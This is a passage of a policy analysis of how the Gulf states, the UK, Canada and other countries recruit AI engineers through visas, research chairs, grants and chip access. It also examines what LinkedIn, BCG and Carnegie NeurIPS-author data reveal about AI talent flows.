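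Most foreign employees in the UAE live on a permit that their employer sponsors. If the job ends, the permit ends after a grace period of up to six months. The golden visa, which the UAE introduced in 2019, does not depend on an employer or any other sponsor. It is renewable, usually lasts ten years and covers the holder's family. Since 2022, skilled professionals have needed a bachelor's degree, a UAE employment contract and a salary of at least 30,000 dirhams (about $8,200) a month to qualify.

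Almost any engineer whom TII or MBZUAI wanted would earn enough to meet the visa's salary requirement. A 29-year-old without a doctorate, whom the Chinese science foundation's fund would reject, could qualify in the UAE. The visa is not specific to AI engineers, since an airline's finance director could also qualify and property investors have a separate route, but it makes the state-backed employers' offers more attractive.

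Golden visa holders who lose their jobs can normally stay until the visa expires, but they must meet the conditions again to renew it. They therefore depend more on the state's approval than on an employer's. Scientists can apply through a separate route, which requires a recommendation from an official body. Since 2021, some scientists and specialists have been able to become citizens, but only if a ruler's court, a local executive council or the federal cabinet nominates them. Living in Abu Dhabi for twenty years does not give an engineer a right to citizenship.

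Saudi Arabia's ordinary residence permit also depends on an employer, but premium residency, which began in 2019, does not, and its holders can leave and return without an exit visa. It was first offered as permanent status for 800,000 riyals (about $213,000) or a renewable one-year permit for 100,000 riyals. In 2024 the government added a five-year "special talent" permit for executives, scientists and researchers for 4,000 riyals (about $1,070), though applicants still need a Saudi employment contract that pays above a minimum salary.

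Official sources credit these schemes with attracting people. According to Dayanand's *UAE jobs market shows renewed hiring momentum, LinkedIn report finds*, a report that LinkedIn prepared with the UAE's foreign trade ministry lists long-term visas among the country's attractions. However, the ministry is responsible for the policy, and Dayanand gives no estimate of how many people would have come without it.

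### What the AI talent ranking counts

The UAE ranked second in the world for net AI talent migration in LinkedIn data that Stanford HAI published. Jassem (2026) reported the ranking in *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers*, a June article for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. In 2025 the UAE gained 4.40 AI specialists for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in the country. Luxembourg gained 5.23, Saudi Arabia 1.77, the United States 1.22 and the United Kingdom 1.04.

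The size of the UAE's lead is uncertain. Another chart in the same report, covering 2021 to 2025, gives the UAE's latest figure as 6.52 and Luxembourg's as 7.76. The UAE ranks second in both charts, but its rate is almost 50% higher in one than in the other.

LinkedIn calculates the figure from members who change the location on their profile. Among those it classes as AI talent, it subtracts departures from arrivals, divides the result by the country's total LinkedIn membership at the end of the year and multiplies by 10,000. Dividing by membership favors small countries. At the UAE's published rate, a country with 8 million members would gain about 3,500 people, while at the United States' rate, a country with 200 million members would gain about 24,000.

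The definition of AI talent is also very broad. According to Stanford HAI, it covers anyone who has listed at least two AI engineering skills on their LinkedIn profile or has ever held an AI job. *LinkedIn data*, a method note on the OECD's AI website, explains that members report their own skills, which include machine learning, image processing and TensorFlow, a common programming tool. Data scientist counts as an AI job, so an analyst with that title who moves from London to Dubai to predict which of a bank's customers will miss a loan payment counts as much as someone who has led a training run at Google.

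Stanford HAI counts 0.88 percent of American LinkedIn members as AI talent. LinkedIn has more than 200 million members in the United States, so this group includes at least 1.7 million people. The ranking could stay the same even if none of the estimated 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would consider working for the UAE.

Demand for AI skills in the Gulf has grown well beyond research. AI jobs made up about 2.87 percent of UAE job advertisements in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026*. TradeArabia's *AI hiring gains pace in Gulf, though most industries lag* (2026) reports that the share of professional vacancies in the Gulf that ask for AI skills has nearly tripled in four years, although most industries still do little of this hiring.

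Growth rates can also make a small talent pool look large. The share of LinkedIn members in the UAE who count as AI talent rose by 121 percent between 2019 and 2025, the fastest rise of any country in Stanford HAI's data, and Saudi Arabia's rose by 113 percent. But neither country was among the top fifteen for the share itself, which Israel led with 2.1 percent. Switzerland and Singapore ranked highest in Stanford HAI's narrower count of AI researchers and developers per head.

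The ranking also omits some successful recruitment. An engineer who leaves a nearby company for MBZUAI's California office does not change country and so is not counted in the UAE's total.

### The war with Iran

All these rankings describe 2025. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which is across the Gulf from the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The best figures on what followed come from *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which tracks the moves of 222 million people with at least a bachelor's degree. In 2025 the UAE attracted nearly 194,000 such people, and Saudi Arabia had the highest retention ratio of any major destination, at 2.6. BCG published these figures in June and said it was too early to see any effect of the conflict.

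By December there was a clear change. The Gulf's net gain from January to August 2026 was about 57,000 highly skilled people, compared with 109,000 a year earlier, and its retention ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.5, according to EconoTimes' *Global Skilled-Talent Mobility Rebounds 4.3% as Gulf Gains Slow* (2026). If the ratio is arrivals divided by departures, the rest can be worked out:

| January to August | 2025 | 2026 |
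|---|---|---|
| Net gain | 109,000 | 57,000 |
| Retention ratio | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Implied arrivals | about 193,000 | about 171,000 |
| Implied departures | about 84,000 | about 114,000 |

On that reading, departures rose by about a third while arrivals fell by about a tenth. These figures are rough because BCG rounds its ratios, but the rise in departures seems to have hurt the Gulf more than the fall in arrivals. The Gulf still gained more people than it lost.

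The war is the most obvious explanation for the fall, although EconoTimes does not name it as the cause. Highly skilled moves worldwide rose by 4.3 percent in the year to June 2026, and arrivals in Japan and India each rose by 27 percent, so a general reluctance to move abroad can't explain a fall in one region. January and most of February came before the war, so the figures for the war months alone were probably worse.

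The LinkedIn report describes a recovery in the UAE. Dayanand writes that hiring and arrivals were improving by June after a weak start to the year, but gives no percentages for the fall or the improvement. In September, TradeArabia's *91% UAE professionals 'plan to stay put in the country'* (2026) reported that 91% of professionals in the UAE planned to stay, but the survey covered people still there that month and left out everyone who had already gone.

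BCG's total runs to the end of August, so it includes some of the months when LinkedIn recorded an improvement. The two accounts are compatible if the recovery began from a low point and was still incomplete by the end of summer.

None of the figures separates AI engineers from accountants or doctors, but the residence rules suggest how the war may have affected the engineers. An engineer on an employer's permit who lost a job that spring would have had a few months to find another, while a golden visa holder could have waited abroad and come back. Frontier engineers usually have good offers elsewhere, so they were probably among the freest to leave.

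### Whether money and chips can buy a frontier team

Falcon is the best evidence that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can train large models. Abu Dhabi set up an institute, hired a team, rented chips and within about three years had one of the largest open models in the world. K2 Horizon suggests that a second institute can also train models at scale. Ata reports in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* that the World Bank cited the Falcon models in a 2026 report that put the UAE among the world's leaders in AI.

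State money also matters more in the UAE and Saudi Arabia than it would in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that private investors put $2.0 billion into Saudi AI companies in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Without state funding, both Gulf countries would have few well-equipped research jobs for engineers.

However, the United States attaches conditions to the chips. Since October 2023 it has required a license to export advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42. The rest would go to American companies building data centers in the UAE, and chips controlled by a company such as OpenAI or Microsoft are of no direct use to researchers at TII.

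In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 35,000 GB300s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Both companies also sell computing power to customers, so their own researchers would have only part of it.

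The Gulf states' recruitment is vulnerable because the United States can refuse their next order of chips. Chips already delivered would keep working but would be well behind the newest ones within a few years, and an engineer deciding whether to move a family to Riyadh has to think that far ahead. The United States has used this leverage before. As G42 prepared for Microsoft's investment, it agreed under American pressure to remove Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its holdings in Chinese companies.

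The other weakness is dependence on a few foreign staff, which Falcon also illustrates. The technical paper on the first Falcon models, from November 2023, lists only 14 authors, several of whom had come through LightOn, a French company that worked with TII. Three of them, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, founded Adaptive ML that year. Another, Guilherme Penedo, went to Hugging Face and built public training datasets there. TII thereby lost much of the experience that had gone into making Falcon.

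Both countries are trying to train their own people. In October 2026, MBZUAI chose the first recipient of a fellowship for Emirati AI researchers. The recipient will study at Oxford (Christou, *MBZUAI fellowship puts Emiratis at forefront of AI research*, 2026). In November, Humain started a program that teaches individuals and organizations to build and use AI (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN launches new programme to build next-gen AI Talent*, 2026). A single fellowship and a course in applied skills will not replace a departing model-training team soon.

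Abu Dhabi has also invested in frontier AI without hiring anyone. Its investment company MGX is a partner in Stargate, the venture that plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI in the United States. The investment gives Abu Dhabi a financial return and some influence, but the engineers and their know-how stay in America.

So far, the Gulf states have used money and chips to build capable teams, but these teams are still behind the leading companies. There is little sign that the states have attracted many of the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to frontier development. But only 14 people are credited with Falcon, compared with 559 for Llama 3, so a state could build a serious team by recruiting a small number of people and could lose it if a small number left.

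## Visa schemes and research chairs in the UK, Canada and other countries

The UK, Canada and many other countries recruit with less money than the Gulf states and less central direction than China. They mostly offer the right to live and work there, which helps people who already have a reason to move, but newcomers have to get their salary and computing power from a private employer. Some countries also pay, usually through a research chair or grant at a university, and that funding can itself be a reason to move.

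### How a visa works as an offer

An engineer considering a visa needs to know who can qualify, who decides, how long the decision takes, whether they need a job offer first and what happens if that job ends. The fee matters little on a frontier engineer's salary, though it can deter a junior researcher with a family.

Some governments select people mainly by salary. Officials only have to check a contract or a payslip, and well-paid company engineers pass easily. Other governments select by achievement. An immigration officer can't be expected to tell an important training method from a trivial one, so the British government asks an outside body to assess the applicant, a step called endorsement.

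If a visa requires a job offer, employers mostly decide who gets it, and an engineer who wants to explore options before taking a job or start a company cannot use it. If the visa also depends on keeping that job, its holder can lose the right to stay when the employer closes the team.

Most of these visas are open to many professions. Actors, architects and AI specialists can all use the UK's Global Talent visa, so it is part of a state effort to recruit only when officials choose a particular engineer and offer to help with the move.

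### An application to the UK

A hypothetical recruit is a 31-year-old Indian engineer in San Francisco with a bachelor's degree and six years' experience training language models. The engineer has an H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, is named in the published list of contributors to a well-known model, and would move with a spouse.

The UK's Global Talent visa does not require a job offer, language proficiency or a minimum salary, and the government's guide, *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*, lists AI among the fields it covers. An engineer applies to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for endorsement as a "leader or potential leader". The Home Office passes the application to Tech Nation, an organization with expertise in technology businesses. Tech Nation reads the engineer's CV, three letters of recommendation and up to ten pieces of evidence.

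Collecting that evidence may be the hardest part, since AI companies keep their best methods secret and the engineer may not be free to describe the work that makes them valuable. Letters from well-known researchers would help, as would the contributor list. Academics can cite their publications and apply through a scientific academy instead. An application is valid under the *Global Talent caseworker guidance* only if it goes to a body that covers the applicant's field.

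Endorsement costs £561 and usually takes five to eight weeks. The visa costs another £205 and takes about three weeks if the engineer applies from abroad, so the whole process takes two to three months if the engineer does one step after the other. Each person also pays £1,035 a year toward the health service. Over five years, the fees and health payments come to £5,941 for the engineer and the same for a spouse, or £11,882 for the couple.

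Once in Britain, the engineer could join a company, start one, or stop working without telling the Home Office. A leader can apply to settle permanently after three years and a potential leader after five, provided they have earned money in their field. Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026) reports that the government proposed in November 2025 to make most visa holders wait longer, potentially 10 or 15 years, but to keep a three-year path for Global Talent holders.

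An engineer on the ordinary Skilled Worker visa would be less secure, because the visa requires a sponsoring employer and holders who lose their job usually have 60 days to find another. The government said in its October 2026 budget that it would "work towards" allowing the most highly skilled up to six months, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe's 'most pro-business migration system'*.

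The UK issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). That was about the same as in 2024 and 10 percent below the peak in 2023. About 3,900 of the 2025 visas (59 percent) went to main applicants across all fields, including physics and fashion, and the rest went to their families.

In August, Alencar (2026) reported in *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time* that the government now lets more than 100 businesses, including the drugmaker AstraZeneca and the carmaker Jaguar, recommend people for the visa. This could help an engineer with a strong but secret record, because a company that wants to hire someone can find out more about their work than an outside assessor can.

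### British headhunters, grants and refunds

In June 2025 the UK set up a Global Talent Taskforce to seek out researchers, entrepreneurs and investors abroad. It reports to the prime minister and the finance minister, who doubled its resources in January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). The firm describes the taskforce as a "headhunting and concierge" unit.

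The UK's Global Talent Taskforce recruits actively, but on a small scale. In August 2026 the Government Recruitment Service's job advert *Global Talent Account Manager* (2026) offered two posts in the Taskforce, which supports a small number of exceptional people, at £57,511 to £68,328 a year. The Taskforce has no visa of its own. Its recruits use existing routes, mainly the Global Talent visa, as DavidsonMorris' *New UK Global Talent Taskforce* explains.

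The £54 million Global Talent Fund, the main source of relocation money, funds universities and research institutes over five years. DavidsonMorris notes that it covers all eligible relocation and research costs, including visa fees for researchers and their families. The UK government expects it to bring up to 80 scientists, or about £675,000 for each. Four had arrived by January 2026 and universities had recruited four more, according to Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers*. Two of the latest four were computer scientists moving to Cambridge from universities in Tokyo and Singapore.

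Britain also funds AI researchers through the Turing AI Fellowships, which it started in 2019 with £46 million. Each fellowship pays for a research program at a university, including salaries. One fellow, Samuel Kaski, took a post at Manchester and kept leading a research group in Finland. The UK therefore accepts the kind of dual appointment that troubled American officials when China offered it, though Kaski's was public and both universities knew about it.

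Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund that invests in British AI start-ups, makes the offer closest to a frontier engineer's needs. Each company it backs gets ten free visas for research staff, with decisions made within one working day. Start-ups can also receive up to a million GPU-hours on public supercomputers (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026), in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

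A million GPU-hours is a substantial grant. Isambard-AI, the largest of the public machines, uses Nvidia GH200 chips. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips would deliver about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a million GPU-hours, which is more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow in a single training run. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million GPU-hours on slower chips to train its V3 model in 2024, so a British start-up could use the grant to train a capable model, but one well behind the 2026 frontier.

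The UK can't currently make many such grants. The public system had just over 5,500 GPUs in August, according to Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026). Together they would take about eight days to supply a million GPU-hours. The government plans to expand capacity 20-fold by 2030, to the equivalent of about 110,000 of today's chips. Elon Musk's company xAI already had around 200,000 at one site in 2025.

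Visa fee refunds have been modest. In January 2026 the UK Treasury promised them to "select trailblazers in deep tech sectors" and to people joining promising companies, according to Bloomberg's *UK Seeks to Ease Global Talent Visas as Reeves Heads to Davos* (2026). The AI minister then promised founders a dedicated AI stream with refunds and faster processing, according to City AM's *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent*.

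A general refund scheme for growing companies in technology, clean energy and life sciences followed in June. EIG Law's *UK Launches Visa Fee Reimbursement for Scale-Up Businesses* gives the limits as £25,000 a year for each company and £5,000 for each hire, including family members. Even if every fee were eligible, the £5,000 limit would cover less than half of the imagined couple's £11,882. The scheme runs until March 1, 2027, unless the government extends it or the money runs out first.

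### Canada's offer to H-1B holders

On July 16, 2023, Canada opened a work permit to people living in the United States on H-1B visas. It lasted up to three years, let them work for almost any employer, and required no job offer. The government set a limit of 10,000 applications, which applicants reached within two days.

The rush of applications showed that many H-1B holders wanted an alternative, but they could keep their American jobs and hold the Canadian permit as insurance. The limit covered fewer than one in fifty of the roughly 600,000 H-1B holders in the United States, and an accountant qualified on the same terms as an AI engineer. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government promised H-1B holders another accelerated pathway but did not yet set out the terms.

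The engineer in San Francisco could instead use Canada's Global Talent Stream, a standing route for technology workers. This requires a job offer, for example from an AI company in Toronto. Software engineers are on the list of eligible occupations, and the company doesn't have to show that it first looked for a Canadian. It must commit to benefits for the local labor market, such as training Canadian staff, and pay a C$1,000 fee. The government aims to process the company's request in ten business days.

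The engineer then applies for a work permit, which costs C$155 plus C$85 for fingerprints and a photograph. Canada aims to process applications from abroad within two weeks. The couple could therefore be in Toronto about a month after the company applied, at far lower cost than in the UK. The spouse could normally get a work permit too.

But this permit ties the engineer to the Toronto company. If the job ended, the engineer could stay until the permit expired but would need new authorization to work elsewhere. Permanent residence would remove that restriction. Canada grants it to skilled workers mainly through Express Entry, a points system based on age, education, language and work experience. Engineers who have trained frontier models get no more points for their experience than other software engineers who have worked for the same number of years.

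### Canada's research chairs

Canada pays senior academics much more generously. On August 27, 2026, it announced the first recruits to its C$1.7 billion Global Impact+ Research Talent Initiative. *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline* (Riehl, 2026) reports that 64 researchers will receive C$504 million over eight years, and that 48 of them came from the United States, four from the UK and two from China. The 2025 budget had set a goal of 100.

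The average award is about C$7.9 million, or just under C$1 million a year. Most of a research chair's money normally goes on assistants, students and equipment, so the award is a poor guide to the holder's salary. The four chairs in the program's higher tier, the Eddie Goldenberg Distinguished Research Chairs, all went to people from American institutions, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S* (2026).

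The program covers several fields, including AI, health and the environment. Canada has also paid for chairs specifically in AI since 2017 through CIFAR, a research organization that works with AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Both programs suit people with an academic record. The San Francisco engineer, who has no doctorate and may have few papers, would be an unlikely choice for either program or for China's grants for young overseas scientists.

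### The opening that US policy creates

Riehl links Canada's success in recruiting American academics to the Trump administration's cuts to research funding and restrictions on what scholars could study. Visa changes matter more for engineers at companies.

Employers apply for H-1B visas on a worker's behalf. Companies compete for 85,000 new ones a year, while universities are exempt from the cap. On September 19, 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications. A month later, officials limited the fee to applications for people outside the United States. It did not apply to foreign students who moved to an H-1B after graduating or to existing holders who renewed.

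Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, a federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that an appeals court refused in July to put the Massachusetts ruling on hold. Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and on September 30 a third judge blocked it because the government had not followed the proper procedure. By late November the Department of Homeland Security had suspended the fee while the cases continued.

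In August the department also proposed a permanent replacement, a draft rule that would charge $103,265 for every H-1B application under the annual cap. Foreign graduates of American universities who take company jobs would no longer avoid the charge. The law limits such fees to the cost of processing, and the department argues that this includes the costs of other agencies in the immigration system. AIP expects legal challenges.

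A fee of this size would barely affect the hiring of established frontier engineers. The first H-1B term is normally three years, so $103,265 comes to about $34,000 a year. That is 3.4 percent of a $1 million salary but 23 percent of a $150,000 salary. Leading researchers can also use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap and was never subject to the fee. Since early 2026, the H-1B lottery has also favored applicants who are highly paid for their occupation.

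Other countries are therefore most likely to attract people at the start of their careers and those who would work for small companies. If a start-up can't afford to bring a new graduate to California, the graduate may go to Toronto or London and acquire tacit know-how there. Canada or Britain would not see the benefit for some years.

Uncertainty could affect senior people too. Anderson (2026) reports in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that the administration further restricted the hiring of skilled foreigners when it renewed the fee. The Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* argues that the US is rewriting its rules on recruiting scientists and engineers with far less public attention than the border receives. An engineer who plans to raise children in the US may worry more about what the rules will be in five years than about a fee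 that an employer would pay.

### Schemes in Europe, Asia and Australia

Entry rules elsewhere differ most in how they treat a job offer and the loss of a job:

| Visa | Main test | Job offer needed? | If the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent | Endorsement or a major prize | No | Can stay |
| Canada Global Talent Stream | Listed occupation or a referral | Yes | Can stay until the permit expires, but needs new authorization to work elsewhere |
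| EU Blue Card | Salary, plus a degree or IT experience | Yes | Three months to find another job, or six after two years |
| Japan J-Skip | Salary of ¥20 million, plus a master's degree or ten years' experience | Yes | Can lose the status after three months without qualifying work |
| Singapore ONE Pass | Salary of S$30,000 a month | No | Can stay until the pass expires |
| Australia National Innovation | Invitation based on achievements | No | Can stay permanently |

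The engineer in San Francisco earns far more than Japan's minimum but would fail its test because they have only a bachelor's degree and six years' experience. They could still use Japan's ordinary points-based visa. Singapore's pass would be straightforward for someone who had earned a frontier salary at a large company. Australia grants permanent residence from the start and gives priority to critical technologies, including AI, but applicants can't be sure of an invitation.

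None of these visas comes with a salary. Governments that want to pay researchers do it separately, and the money nearly always goes through a host institution:

| Program | What it pays | Is it for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent Fund | £54 million for up to 80 people | Not specifically |
| Canada Global Impact+ chairs | C$504 million for the first 64 people | AI is one of several fields |
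| Germany's Humboldt Professorship for AI | Up to €5 million each over five years | Yes |
| European Research Council supplement | Up to €2 million each, on top of a normal grant | No |
| South Korea's Brain Pool Plus | Up to 600 million won each a year | Not specifically |

Germany's professorship targets AI academics most directly. One of the first went to Daniel Rückert, a specialist in medical imaging, who moved from Imperial College London to the Technical University of Munich. The award provides €5 million to fund a whole research group and requires a full move to Germany.

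The European supplement helps scientists in any field who set up in an EU or associated country. It is part of Choose Europe, a €500 million program that the European Commission launched in May 2025, clearly with American researchers in mind. The Commission has since set aside €58 million for networks that train, keep and attract scientists working on AI. Under a parallel French program, Choose France for Science, the state pays up to half the cost of bringing a researcher from abroad. AI is one of the French program's priorities.

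Japan announced a package of about ¥100 billion in June 2025 to attract foreign researchers. South Korea's Brain Pool Plus can support a scientist for up to ten years. The full rate is about $430,000 a year, which has to cover research costs as well as the scientist's income.

### Whether a visa can attract frontier engineers

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that a visa can't match the several million dollars a year and enormous computing power that American companies can offer frontier engineers. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argues that Britain can beat other middle powers in attracting AI specialists but that access to capital remains a barrier. Alex DePledge, who advises the British finance minister on entrepreneurship, made a similar point when Sovereign AI launched: "We don't have a talent problem in the UK—we have a scale problem."

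The objection is weaker in countries where the American companies have offices. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers there. An engineer in London can run experiments on chips in Iowa, so a country can attract frontier engineers without owning the machines they use. The government gives them the right to live there while their employer provides pay and computing power.

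In that case, though, the company could usually sponsor the engineer on an ordinary work visa. The Global Talent visa mainly adds the freedom to leave the company later. That matters to engineers who want to start their own company, which would be much harder on a Skilled Worker visa. Former DeepMind researchers did so with Cursive, one of the start-ups to which Sovereign AI has given computing time. Because they already worked for DeepMind, their case is better evidence that Britain can keep frontier engineers than that it can attract them.

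The record of the Global Talent visa doesn't suggest that it brings in many people of this kind. The Migration Advisory Committee, the government's independent adviser on immigration, concluded in its *Talent routes review* (November 2026) that the route was "largely meeting its objectives", according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. But the route's main users are academics, and average earnings on it are similar to those on the Skilled Worker route after adjusting for industry.

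Between 8 and 21 percent of the main applicants who got the visa in 2022–23 earned less than £12,571 in their second year. The range is wide because some of those with no recorded earnings may never have come to Britain or have since left. Low-paid artists account for part of the result, and a low income does not prove low ability. Still, the endorsing bodies are clearly selecting for qualities other than those AI companies pay for.

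The committee also estimated that each person who arrived in 2022–23 would pay about £420,000 more in taxes over their lifetime than they cost the state. That figure includes people who would have come on another visa, so it overstates what the route has added.

There was no surge in Britain after the United States announced its H-1B fee. But the fee came only in September 2025 and did not apply to people already in the United States, so the flat total for that year is weak evidence about its effect. American interest has grown over a longer period. US citizens received about four times as many Global Talent visas in 2025 as in 2020, though from a low base.

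Research chairs can compete better for people who care more about choosing their own problems than about pay. They can also fund some computing power. The average Canadian chair's annual award, if spent entirely on renting H100s at $2 an hour each, a typical price in 2025, would keep about 40 running all year. That is too few to train a frontier model, but the study of past innovations that Scher cites suggests it is enough to develop many new methods.

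## Whether the programs change where researchers work

Governments usually report a talent program's success as a headcount, such as 8,000 recruits for the Thousand Talents Plan or 64 for Canada's new research chairs. A headcount doesn't show the program's additionality, the share of recruits who would not have come without it. If a program recruits 100 people, and 60 of them would have moved anyway, to be near their parents or take a job, its additionality is 40 percent.

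The cost of each extra person is the cost per recruit divided by the share of recruits who came because of the program. The UK's Global Talent Fund expects to spend about £675,000 on each scientist. If 40 percent of them came because of the fund, it would be paying about £1.7 million for each scientist Britain gained.

National totals can also mislead because they count the AI researchers working in a country on a given date, not how many arrive or leave over a year. Talent programs mainly try to increase arrivals, but the total also grows when local graduates enter the field and stay. A country can therefore gain researchers quickly even if it recruits hardly anyone from abroad.

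Fortune (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers of any country, although the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017 and by 80 percent in the past year. For every 100 who arrived in 2017, about 11 arrived in the latest year and 55 in the year before. More still enter than leave, so the total number there has stayed large.

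### Where conference authors work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), a much-quoted count by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, puts China ahead. It covers people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang analyzed 10,280 of those authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

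A researcher's origin was defined as the country of their first degree, so someone who grew up in Beijing and went to college in Boston counts as American.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 57% | 69% |

The last row is China's retention rate. The United States retained 89 percent of its own researchers in 2025, South Korea 77 percent and Europe 60 percent.

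About half of the growth in China's share came from a larger supply of Chinese graduates, and the other half from a larger proportion of them working in China. In the table, Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from 26 percent of all authors in 2022 (57 percent of 46 percent) to 39 percent in 2025. If retention had stayed at 57 percent, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 percent.

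People working in China who took their first degree elsewhere made up only 1 or 2 percent of authors in 2025. China's K visa for young scientists began that October, too late to affect the count.

A researcher who took a bachelor's degree in Shanghai and a doctorate in California, and then returned on a state award, still counts as retained. So the 12-point rise in retention could include some people whom talent programs brought home.

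China still had a net loss of 1,729 researchers, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145. These figures appear to be the number of authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, rather than one year's migration. About 5,860 authors took their first degree in China and about 4,170 worked there, a difference of 1,690. Rounding would explain the small gap from the published figure. Many of the moves behind the net loss therefore happened years ago, and China could still have gained researchers in 2025.

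The change since 2022 is less certain than the 2025 shares because the two editions sampled researchers differently. The earlier edition used a much smaller random sample, while the new one used authors with full career histories on OpenReview, the website where NeurIPS receives papers. Researchers enter these histories themselves, and Ma and Yang processed them with AI tools and human checks (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). If researchers in one country are more likely to complete their profiles, the count will overstate that country's share.

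### What the 30-to-1 ratio compares

The study found that for every 30 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States, one US-origin researcher works in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1.

Some news reports presented this as a rate of return. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one had moved from there to China. The Straits Times wrote of one researcher making "the opposite journey", which readers could easily mistake for a rate of return too.

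Neither side of the ratio includes researchers who return to China. Yang Zhilin earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yang would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China. If a thousand people did the same, the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States would fall, but the number of US-origin researchers in China would not change.

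The ratio also depends on very few people. According to KrASIA, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and the Carnegie study found that this share had since risen by 4 percentage points. On those figures, the 2025 sample includes about 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, so the ratio implies only about 50 US-origin researchers in China. Another 20 in China would have lowered the ratio to about 21 to 1.

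### How many Chinese researchers went home

Measuring the rate at which researchers return home requires following the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this for 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked or studied at US institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

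Because the sample has only 100 people, the true rate of return to China could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent. Even the top of that range is too low to explain the growth in China's share of Chinese-origin authors. In 2019, 56 percent of them were at US institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. If a tenth of those in the United States had gone home and nothing else had changed, the share in China would have risen to about 43 percent, compared with the 69 percent that the Carnegie study found in 2025.

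Most of the increase must therefore have come from newer researchers, who either never left or returned early in their careers. This comparison is rough, because the 2019 sample had only 675 authors and the two groups are different. Sheehan and Zhuang also give the US share of all authors in 2022 as 42 percent, so it may have fallen by 8 points since then, not 12.

The few who returned were unusually influential. Two founded companies, including Yang, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. A state might consider a whole program worthwhile if it brought back one such founder. But Sheehan and Zhuang do not report whether any of the ten received a state award, and a founder with private investors has little need for one.

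### Who built DeepSeek's models

In a study published in June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main technical papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had at least ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. No program for bringing scientists back to China could have recruited these people, because they were already there.

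Among the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. This is consistent with the 10 percent in Sheehan and Zhuang's study because Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so most of them were bound to be in China. Their data would not include a Chinese researcher who stayed at Google.

The study found that 80 DeepSeek authors had some US affiliation. They were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China. Thirteen authors had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also left. Some of DeepSeek's know-how therefore probably came from people who had trained in America, though the data do not show whether they returned because of a state program, a job or a visa problem.

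### How well conference authors represent frontier engineers

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect stand-in for frontier AI engineers. Scher and colleagues estimate that 5,000 technical staff work at top AI companies. There are about five times as many NeurIPS authors, and many of them are academics. The institutions with the most top researchers in the Carnegie study were Peking University, Tsinghua University and KAIST, in South Korea. Google had ranked first in 2022.

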